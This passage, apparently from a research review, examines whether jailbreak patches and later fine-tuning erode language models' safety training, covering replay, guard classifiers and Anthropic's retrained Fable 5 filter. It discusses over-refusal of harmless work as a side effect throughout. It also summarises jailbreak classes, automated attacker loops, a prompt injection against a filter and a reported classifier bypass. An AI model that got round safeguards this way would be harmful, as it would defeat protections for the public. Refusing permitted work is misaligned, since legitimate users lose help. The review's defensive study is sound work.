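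Some of the worst results were measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 4B seemed to give harmful answers to 48.7% of the safety prompts, up from 27.0%. But training on such questions had led models to answer safety prompts with single letters, many of which the guard classifier rated as unsafe. Results also depended on the benchmark. After maths training, Llama 8B was safer than before on one benchmark and less safe on another.

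Later training can still weaken safety even when general knowledge is largely preserved. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama model tested by Guo and colleagues kept an MMLU score of 65.3, close to its original level, but attack success reached 44.8%. The equivalent rule for patches would be to compare side effects only between patches that block the attack equally well.

The training objective may affect how easy a model is to jailbreak once training runs long enough. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models were about equally easy to jailbreak. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, SFT and DPO had become the most vulnerable. Two alternatives were less vulnerable on Llama 3.1 8B after 800,000 tokens of maths. ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, had an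 attack success rate of 8.7% but solved only 60.0% of the maths problems. Inoculation prompting, where some training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour so that the model associates that behaviour with being asked for it, had a rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

The paper concludes that the objective becomes a main driver of robustness, but its averages over all training lengths don't show this. On the maths task, SFT averaged 8.5%, lower than four of the other five objectives. The paper recommends penalising drift from the original model's answers, but that objective had the highest average, 11.5%. On the other three tasks, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the differences were well within the margins of error. ORPO also trained on pairs that included unsafe answers as the rejected option, which plain SFT did not use, so part of ORPO's advantage could come from the extra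 safety data.

### Recovery from one example

Later training can easily remove refusals, but they are also easy to restore. In *Safety at One Shot*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored them with a single training example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. They used an algorithm to select it from 256 candidates and trained on it ten times. The table shows attack success rates for models that had first been trained to summarise conversations.

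| Model | Original | After summary training | After one safety example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The models' summaries were still as good as before. The method also worked after much more damaging training and on GPT-4.1, where OpenAI's service required at least ten examples.

The paper's explanation is that refusals of very different requests all push the weights in nearly the same direction. For each layer, the gradient of the safety example is a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ The share of the gradient in the $k$ strongest directions is

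$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

Twenty directions, out of the thousands possible, accounted for between 86% and 95% of the gradient, which makes it what is called a low-rank matrix. This alone proves little, because each token adds at most one direction to a layer's gradient, so the gradient of any short text is low-rank. Two other results are stronger evidence. The directions from one general refusal overlapped by 0.85 to 0.94 with those from the whole candidate set, where 1 would be a perfect match. Moving the weights along only the top 20 directions also restored safety.

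All three models in the table ended up with lower attack success than they had originally, so the example may also have made them refuse harmless requests. Scores on MMLU and on a conversation test didn't drop, so the models can't have been refusing everything, but the paper's main tests include no borderline harmless prompts. Over-refusal is worth checking because the repair that Nikkumbh and colleagues tried also used only a few refusals, and it raised over-refusal in English. If all refusals share a few directions, shifting a model along them will affect harmless requests too.

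### Erased or suppressed?

Training on a single question about security checks restored a model's refusals of requests about drugs, fraud and violence. One example seems unlikely to have taught the model all of these refusals from scratch. The recovery is therefore hard to reconcile with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes forgetting as new updates overwriting the weights that held the old skill, so that only retraining can bring it back.

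Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in eight chat models. They then applied it, unchanged, to 138 versions of those models that had gone through harmless fine-tuning. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The effect of fine-tuning appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions that refused less, compared with 87% in versions that had kept their refusals.

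So the models still detected the harm, but it affected their answers less. This is consistent with the idea that safety training mainly affects how an answer starts. Guo and colleagues also found support for this idea when they opened each answer with a fixed apology. Without changing any weights, this cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that had earlier been trained on 10,000 safety examples.

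Safety training is therefore better described as suppressed than erased, though the evidence doesn't settle the question. Cao and colleagues note that base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training. Later training might leave that older knowledge intact but erase the link from recognising harm to refusing, which safety training adds and a model can quickly relearn. Giving the same single example to a model that never had safety training would help to settle this, but none of these studies did so. In the apology test, the same opening reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in a model trained on only 256 safety examples. The opening worked better in the model with more safety training, which suggests that some of that training was still there.

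The probe results are also weaker on unfamiliar prompts. On requests from sources not used to train the probe, the gap at the end of the request shrank to a median of 84% in the versions that refused less. The study also tested only undisguised requests. A jailbreak patch has to teach a model to recognize harmful requests that are disguised, which a base model may never have learned to do. Later training could therefore erase that skill while leaving the model able to recognize undisguised requests.

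## Does a new patch weaken earlier safety training?

The evidence so far suggests that a new patch preserves or strengthens a model's refusals of plainly harmful requests, but can weaken its handling of harms that the patch data doesn't cover. Researchers have hardly tested whether a new patch reopens older jailbreaks.

Suppose the developer has patched the locksmith role-play (class A) and now patches translation into Welsh (class B). After the Welsh patch, the model might help with an undisguised burglary request or answer the locksmith prompt again. It might also get worse at something neither patch covered, such as declining to write abuse about a religious group.

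Most of the forgetting experiments in the previous section trained models on ordinary tasks, such as maths or general instructions, so they apply only partly to patches. A patch usually includes ordinary conversations, which can weaken safety training in the same way, but its refusals counteract this. Training on refusals of very different requests seems to move the weights in nearly the same direction, so the earlier results probably overstate how much a patch weakens refusals of undisguised requests. They are less informative about class A, because recognising a harmful request inside a role-play is a more specific skill, and training a model to refuse Welsh requests may do nothing to maintain it.

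### Plainly harmful requests

The best direct evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who patched two Llama models against mostly role-play attacks and included a control run on ordinary data. They also tested the models on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer. Where there are two figures, the first is for the harder attacks and the second is for a random selection.

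| Training | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary data | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Attacks only | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary data, longer run | 8.1% | 16.6% |
| Attacks and harmless lookalikes | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.7% |

Ordinary training alone, the control, made the 8B model about six times as likely to answer a plainly harmful request. With the patch, the model almost never answered one. Its rate of harmful answers was about one percentage point lower than before training but nearly seven points lower than the control's, and this second difference measures the effect of the attack examples.

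Some of this protection may be overcaution, because the models trained only on attacks also refused many harmless prompts. But adding harmless lookalikes to the training data reduced that overcaution with almost no increase in compliance with plainly harmful requests.

Good results on undisguised requests did not guarantee good results on jailbreaks. The 8B model trained on random attacks and lookalikes gave no harmful answers to the undisguised requests in ClearHarm, but it was the one that became slightly easier to jailbreak than the original on WildGuardMix. The matching control was even easier to jailbreak, with an attack success rate of 5.0%, so the patch examples probably didn't cause the change. A developer who retested only undisguised requests would still have missed the increase in successful jailbreaks.

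### Harms that the patch data left out

The multilingual MSafeTemp patch made some models more toxic while making them better at refusing harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured toxicity with PolyTox, a multilingual test.

| Model | Before the patch | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apertus 8B | 4.7 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 7.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
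| Olmo 3 7B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

In Apertus 8B, SFT more than doubled the toxicity score but also sharply reduced attack success on translated harmful requests. DPO then reversed most of the rise in toxicity in Apertus 8B, but only about a quarter of the rise in Llama. Olmo and Apertus v1.5 ended up less toxic than they began.

The same SFT lowered the toxicity score of Apertus's base model from 45.9 to 14.4 but raised the finished chat model's score to 11.7. The two models started 41 points apart and ended less than 3 apart, so the new training seems to have replaced much of what the developer had taught the chat model about toxic language with a weaker version. As with the maths scores, it is unclear without a control run whether the safety examples or the general data were responsible.

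A related worry is that hardening a model against one kind of attack leaves it exposed to another. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) found that a different kind of attack succeeded 39.2% of the time against a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. That success rate alone doesn't show that hardening made the model more vulnerable. Even if the model did worse than the version it started from, one comparison between two models could not establish that hardening generally has this effect.

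Averages can also hide larger losses for particular groups. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a base Llama 2 model to label statements about 13 demographic groups as toxic or not, then trained it on yes-or-no commonsense questions. Accuracy on the toxicity task fell by 38 points on average and by about 48 points for statements about Muslims. The largest drop after two other kinds of later training was for statements about the same group. The researchers call the gap between a group's loss and the average loss "biased forgetting".

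They also trained each pair of tasks in both orders. In all nine pairs, training on the second task reduced accuracy on the first more when the first was the safety task. The most extreme case involved BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Accuracy on BBQ fell by 43 points, to 55%, after training on school science questions, while science accuracy fell by 1 point in the reverse order.

The drop may be that large because the model forgot how to say "can't answer". That is the correct response to about half of the BBQ questions, which lack the information needed to answer them, so a model that had forgotten only this would score about 50%. If so, the model forgot it because every science question has an answer, so the later training never required that response. The Welsh patch could weaken the locksmith patch in a similar way if the only role-plays in the Welsh patch were harmless ones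 with helpful answers.

### How much does replay preserve?

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into later training so that the model keeps the old behaviour. Even a small amount of earlier data can help. Ung and colleagues trained on a safety task, then on an ordinary one, and then returned to the safety task with 5% of its original data, or about 110 examples for the question sets. This nearly restored the accuracy lost during the ordinary training. However, they used the safety data after the accuracy had dropped rather than mixing it into the ordinary training, and most of their safety tasks tested judgement rather than refusal.

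*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) reports that replay and other methods designed to prevent forgetting during fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) extends this to models trained on three tasks in a row and separates two ways in which replay could work.

They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA on code, German news summaries and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. In the replay runs, they added the same 500 examples to every task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless prompts in the style of a jailbreak, paired with helpful answers. The training loss was

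$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

The term $L_{\text{answers}}$ trains the model to give the supplied answers to the replay prompts. The term $L_{\text{match}}$ penalises the squared difference between the model's and the original model's scores for each possible next token. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of run. The table shows averages over three task orders. Attack success is measured on undisguised requests from HarmBench.

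| Replay during the three tasks | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: safe XSTest questions refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model, before the tasks | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| None | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
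| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Training on the supplied answers made Mistral, which had answered half of the harmful requests, refuse almost all of them. It also caused the usual over-refusal, raising Mistral's refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 13.0% to 66.4%. Matching left Mistral unsafe and Llama fairly safe, as they had been before. Scores on the three tasks were similar in every run, so they did not reveal the over-refusal.

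A control used the same batches and number of updates as the replay runs but left out the replay loss. Its average attack success differed by at most 3.3 points from that of the run without replay. The main contrasts held across three random seeds for one task order. Automated judges produced all the labels, and nobody checked the labels for errors by hand.

Without replay, attack success ended above its original level in all six possible task orders. The damage from a task also depended on what came before it. Training on science questions raised Llama's attack success by less than 5 points when it came first, but by 13 and 22 points when it came last. A developer who tests a model after one round of training may therefore underestimate the damage the same training would do later. But later rounds didn't always add to the damage. In one Mistral run, a final round of code training lowered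 attack success by 15 points.

Raising the share of harmless examples in the replay data from 30% to 50% reduced over-refusal. With both replay terms switched on, Mistral's refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

### What a patch would need from replay

These results don't show that replay would preserve a jailbreak patch. The harmful requests in both the replay data and the main tests were all undisguised, and every jailbreak-style prompt in the replay data came with a helpful answer. In the toy model from earlier, this would lower the weight on framing, pushing the model towards treating a jailbreak's style as a sign of safety. The model could refuse every plain harmful request and still become easier to jailbreak. Preserving the locksmith patch would require replay data that includes both locksmith attacks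 and harmless scenes with locksmiths.

The matching term must also use scores from the right model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the original model throughout, which made sense because they wanted to preserve its behaviour. But the original model lacks the locksmith patch and still explains how to get into the flat, so a developer should record the scores from the patched model instead.

Choosing what to replay is harder when the attacks keep changing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) calls it natural to train a new model version on attacks that beat earlier versions. But it warns that hand-written attacks cover too little, so the model may still fail against new attacks in the same scenario.

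### Can the refusal direction serve as a quick check?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed the refusal direction inside the model after each task and measured its cosine similarity to the original. Their results suggest that a developer couldn't detect damage to earlier training by checking whether the direction had moved, instead of rerunning thousands of attacks.

In Mistral, the direction moved about equally far without replay (similarity fell to 0.737) and with the supplied answers (0.718), yet attack success was 69.6% without replay and 1.0% with the supplied answers. With matching alone, the direction barely moved (0.976), and attack success was 46.7%.

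They then erased each model's own refusal direction to see how much refusal depended on it. In Llama, this removed 71% of refusals after matching but only 6% after training on the supplied answers. Refusal may have moved to another layer or direction, or spread over several. They couldn't tell which, because they erased only one direction, taken from one layer, and used 60 test prompts. In each case, a developer can't rely on the old direction to judge whether a model is safe, because it can look intact in an unsafe model and irrelevant in one that refuses nearly everything.

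### Starting again from the original model

A developer can avoid stacking patches by retraining the original model each time a new attack appears. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a loop that does this in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. Their first defender was a version of Llama 3 8B already strongly protected by circuit breaking, the method described earlier that disrupts harmful internal activations.

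An attacker model starts with strategies taken from ten research papers on jailbreaks. It studies its failed attempts, revises them and tries again until it has succeeded on 95% of the harmful goals or used up five rounds. The researchers then train the defender to refuse the successful attacks, adding 20,000 ordinary conversations and the XSTest questions to the training data to limit over-refusal. They train each new defender from the original model instead of the latest one, explicitly to reduce forgetting. They run the whole loop twice.

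They did retest old attacks. The table shows attack success for the original and the two retrained defenders.

| Attack | Original defender | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests hidden in code | 68.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Persuasion | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple Adaptive Attack, not among the starting strategies | 100% | 96% | 38% |

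Three other old attacks never succeeded more than 0.5% of the time. This is encouraging for retraining from a common starting point, but it doesn't show that one patch keeps working after another is added, because the second defender had never been through the first round of training. The first-round attacker succeeded on 73% of goals against the original defender and 4% against the first retrained one, but Wang, Qin and colleagues did not report its success against the second. They tested that defender only against the updated attacker, which succeeded on 7%.

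Retraining also has drawbacks. The developer must keep every useful old attack and train for longer each time, which would be awkward on a daily schedule. GSM8K maths accuracy fell from 75.4% to 68.5% over the two rounds, though the average across all the ability tests hardly changed. The effect on over-refusal is uncertain because the training data included the XSTest questions and the other usefulness tests mainly covered skills and knowledge.

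A more selective approach keeps only the attacks that still cause trouble. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both attacker and defender, and the system stores the defender's failures for later practice. It picks a stored attack $i$ according to the score

$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the defender's latest reward on that attack, from 0 to 1, $n_i$ is how often the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of stored attacks and $c$ is a constant. The first part favours attacks that the model handles badly, and the second favours those it has rarely practised.

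Once the defender's reward passes a threshold, the system treats the attack as solved and deletes it. This saves computing time, but it discards the examples a developer needs to detect forgetting. If the locksmith prompt left the pool on Monday and started working again on Thursday, the replay process would not detect this unless the attacker happened to rediscover the prompt. Developers who use this method should keep a separate archive of solved attacks for testing.

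### Why training on a model's own answers forgets less

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than SFT because the model trains on answers it has just written itself, known as on-policy data. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two on instruction following, exam questions and arithmetic puzzles. They also tested tasks that the training hadn't covered, including two sets of safety prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

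| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on the task | Reinforcement learning: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. All figures are percentage points.

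SFT trains the model to imitate answers from outside, including ones it would almost never have written, and this may require taking probability away from old behaviour. Reinforcement learning can only change the probability of answers the model already produces sometimes, so it tends to make smaller changes. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a toy distribution that had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Training on outside answers pulled probability away from the old peak, while on-policy training mainly moved the new one. On-policy training also caused forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already produced.

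They also tested other features of reinforcement learning. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler algorithm caused about as little forgetting. SFT also caused little or no forgetting when it used answers the model generated afresh before each pass through the data. Answers generated only once, by the starting model, were not enough to prevent forgetting. This fits the control run from Gupta and colleagues, in which harmful answers on ClearHarm still rose after training on the original model's own answers to ordinary prompts.

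Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a way to predict forgetting without testing the old tasks. They found that it tracks how far the trained model's answers on the new task have moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probability for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi$ gives the trained model's. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between this divergence and forgetting, so a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. The divergence could serve as a warning but can't replace the tests.

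The on-policy results are promising for patches but indirect, because none of the training tasks was a safety patch and the average losses combine safety with maths and other skills. On-policy training also needs the model to produce some refusals to reinforce, so if a jailbreak works every time, the developer may have to supply one. The DPO stage of MSafeTemp also used the model's own answers, and toxicity fell after it in all four models. But the experiment had no matching run with outside answers, so it is unclear whether using the model's own answers caused the drop.

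### The missing experiment

To find out whether patches undo one another, researchers would have to patch jailbreak class A, then B, then C, and test new attacks from class A after each patch. The classes could be past tense, role-play and translation. The following runs would all start from the same model.

| Run | Training after patch A | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in sequence | B, then C | Whether attacks from A start working again |
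| Patches with replay | B, then C, each mixed with attacks and lookalikes from earlier patches | How much forgetting replay prevents |
| Ordinary training | Two rounds of ordinary data, with the same number of steps | Whether the patches cause more forgetting than any other training |

A fourth run could train the unpatched model on all three patches at once, to show how well it can handle them together. Researchers should also vary the order of the patches, since task order made a large difference in the sequential study, and repeat each run with different random seeds. At every step, they would need to test the model on plainly harmful requests, harms that none of the three patches cover, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

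Three patches may still be too few to reveal slow forgetting. If a developer patched a model every 24 hours, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, and each patch added 0.1 percentage points to the success rate of class A attacks, a rate of 2% would rise to 38.5% after a year. Each day's change would be one more successful attack per thousand, far too small to notice by comparing today's model with yesterday's. Developers should compare each new version with the one they released immediately after patch A. After 30 days, testing both versions on the same thousand prompts would show about 50 successful attacks on the new one and 20 on the old one.

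## Does patching a separate filter cause fewer side effects?

Retraining a guard classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so the main model can't forget its earlier safety training. But the classifier can forget old attacks and may block more harmless requests. False alarms went up after Anthropic patched the filter on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best-documented commercial case.

### What a filter patch can change

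A guard classifier gives each request $x$ a score $p(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how harmful it seems, and the system blocks the request if the score is above a threshold $t$. Retraining changes the scores, but the developer can then adjust the threshold, for instance so that the filter blocks the same share of harmless prompts as before the patch. A retrained chat model has no such threshold to adjust. In the experiments described earlier, its over-refusal rate rose by between almost zero and more than 75 percentage points.

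Moving the threshold $t$ controls only the overall rate of false alarms. If the locksmith patch raises the score of every story with a locksmith in it, a higher $t$ would bring the total number of false alarms back down, but partly by letting through more requests on other subjects. Novelists who write about locksmiths could still have more requests blocked than before the patch.

A guard is often a fine-tuned language model, so training it on a new attack can make it worse at detecting old ones, for the same reasons as in a chat model. The consequences are milder because the main model still has all its own safety training if, for example, the guard stops detecting past-tense attacks. Guards are also usually much smaller than the models they protect, so a developer can more easily retrain one from scratch on every attack collected so far.

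### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could block a whole jailbreak class after seeing a single example of it. They used six kinds of attack, including very long prompts, conversations that drift towards a harmful request, and requests in code. The chat models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) sat behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads the user's input. For each kind of attack, another model made 1,000 attempts to imitate the example with different harmful goals. The researchers then compared five uses for the imitations:

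- writing text-matching patterns that catch them
- fine-tuning the guard on them
- training a small classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new request
- writing reminders to add to the user's prompt, which steer the chat model away from the attack

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. With one example per kind of attack, it cut attack success by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on unseen variants, such as requests in Morse code after training on other codes. Text-matching patterns also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on the variants. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the guard trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% of the time when it also trained on the full set of imitations.

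Peng and colleagues measured false alarms on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All five methods raised refusals, and fine-tuning the guard raised them least. The increase was small partly because the researchers had set the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate where it was before training. The harmless training examples also came from WildChat, which the guard had probably not been trained on before, so Peng and colleagues note that some of the good result may come from training on similar prompts.

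The test also probably included few benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, such as harmless requests in Morse code, because automated tools had removed inappropriate content from the WildChat prompts.

### Retraining the model against reading the transcript

None of those five methods retrained the chat model. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*. Their task was deliberately narrow. They wanted to stop a model from giving bomb-making help beyond what Wikipedia contains, without affecting its other behavior.

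Three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned to refuse a broad set of known jailbreaks, differed in the share of attacks in their training data. A larger share made the model refuse more harmless requests. The table shows attack success rates on bomb-making requests.

| Attack | Original model | 11% attacks | 15% attacks | 16% attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Known jailbreaks | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
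| Prompts that another model kept refining | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A new handwritten prompt | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Automated search for text to add to the prompt | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |

The patch stopped attacks similar to those in its training data, but each version remained vulnerable to at least one other attack. Wang and colleagues say that more attack data makes a model more robust, which fits the last row but not the results for the handwritten prompt. They graded only ten answers per model for that prompt, so the rise from 10% to 60% is weak evidence that more attack data makes a model less robust.

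For filters with an adjustable threshold, they measured what complete protection would cost. They set the threshold at the lowest score that any successful jailbreak received, then counted the harmless requests that scored at least as high:

$$t^* = \min_j p(j), \qquad R = \frac{\text{harmless requests with } p(x) \ge t^*}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

Here $j$ ranges over the successful jailbreaks. A single jailbreak with a very low score is enough to make $R$ very large. Against the handwritten prompt, $R$ was 18% to 22% for two versions of Llama Guard 2 and 0.24% for a filter built on GPT-4o. But a prompt injection aimed at the GPT-4o filter raised its $R$ to 100%.

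Their own filter, also built on GPT-4o, used a checklist to assess the request and answer together. It blocked 0.12% of harmless requests and withstood four of the five attack types, but missed one of the 321 attacks in the fifth, a set of known jailbreaks. Because the filter outputs only yes or no, the developer can't lower a threshold to catch that one. In a public challenge, people found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts.

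This is some evidence that a filter can protect better than retraining while blocking few harmless requests, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The transcript filter ran on a stronger model than the GPT-3.5 versions it was compared with. The main results also report attack success for retrained models but harmless requests blocked for filters, so they don't compare the two on the same measure. And the harmless requests were general instructions from AlpacaEval, not requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions from a chemistry lesson.

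### Filters go out of date

A filter needs patching even if nobody targets it specifically, because users keep inventing jailbreaks. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

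They then retrained the detector every week, adding new prompts to its training set with the labels it had predicted for them. This reduced misses from 4% to 0.3% while holding false alarms at 0.1% of harmless queries, so the detector did not improve just by blocking more. It did as well as a detector that people had supplied with correct labels every week.

Self-labelling works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If the detector mistakes a new trick for a harmless prompt, the next round of training reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second monitor, which extracts the suspected trick from a user's prompt, combines it with questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This monitor caught some attacks that the detector had missed, but overall it missed more jailbreaks (4.1%) and raised more false alarms (1%) than the detector did.

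The unchanged detector got worse because attacks changed, not because it forgot old ones. The weekly detector trained on old examples along with new ones, which is a form of replay, and Peng and colleagues trained their guard on all six kinds of attack together. So neither experiment shows how quickly a filter would forget an old attack if a developer trained it only on the newest one.

A change to the main model can also make a filter outdated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. Retraining the main model would change those activations, so the developer would probably have to retrain the probe too.

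### The Claude Fable 5 patch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Fable's classifiers blocked requests that could help with cyberattacks, and nearly all requests about biology.

The filters also blocked many requests that Anthropic considered probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin. It helps because a weak jailbreak gets borderline requests past the filter before dangerous ones. Suppose the filter blocks anything that scores above 0.3, a routine security question scores 0.4, and a request for attack code scores 0.9. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 0.2 gets the routine question through, but the request for attack code still scores 0.7 and is blocked. If the threshold were 0.8, the same jailbreak would let that request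 through.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. SC Media reported that security researchers soon complained publicly that the safeguards were blocking harmless work, so some of the false alarms predate the patch.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the cybersecurity filter. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

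The government lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and users got it back the next day with a retrained classifier. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the false-alarm rate from either before or after the patch.

The false alarms that Anthropic reported affected people whose work was well outside the filter's target. In a post on its safeguards after the redeployment, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The filter was meant to block the two most dangerous groups and, because of the safety margin, a large part of the third, which covers low-risk work such as scanning public systems. Debugging is in the benign group, which the filter wasn't meant to block at all. The false alarms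 therefore resemble the spread of refusal in chat models, where training on attacks also led models to refuse requests that shared only the attacks' setting.

### How serious was the bypass?

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the patch had to fix. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials described a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's response to the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the government had given no details at first and that the company never refused to fix anything. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration justified the controls on national security grounds, fearing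 that hostile actors could get around the guardrails.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It said the technique got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique had entered the safety margin without reaching the abilities that set Mythos apart.

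Anthropic's case is more specific because Anthropic names the models it compared, while the officials' claim became public through anonymous sources and without technical evidence. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low rating. Its comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a more determined attacker might have got further with the same technique. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a fully open model.

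The severity of the bypass matters for judging the patch's side effects. If the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, ordinary programmers experienced those side effects from a patch that prevented little harm.

### When a block doesn't look like a refusal

When a request to Fable is blocked, the system usually notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. That model is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and, by August, Opus 5 for biology. A programmer with a harmless question still gets an answer, though from a weaker model, which makes each false alarm less harmful than a refusal.

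In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) recalls that users thought the redeployed Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to the post, an outside benchmarking firm found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This account is second-hand, but Anthropic later compared Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic reported that Mythos solved 60.9% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, and Fable solved 55.8%. That gap comes from the whole set of safeguards, so it can't be used to measure the effect of the June patch alone.

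Ordinary tests of over-refusal would miss all of this. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts on sensitive subjects when it ran without its classifiers or any system prompt. To find the side effects of a filter patch, a tester has to leave the filters on, which isn't necessary when testing a model patch, and record which model wrote each answer.

### Better discrimination or a changed rule?

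Anthropic loosened its filters three times in the following months.

| When | Filter | Reported reduction | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---:|---|
| August 7 | Fable 5, biology | About 85% | Biology requests sent to the weaker model |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | About 60% | Interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| November | Fable 5.2, both | About 55% | Blocks in early testing across three products |

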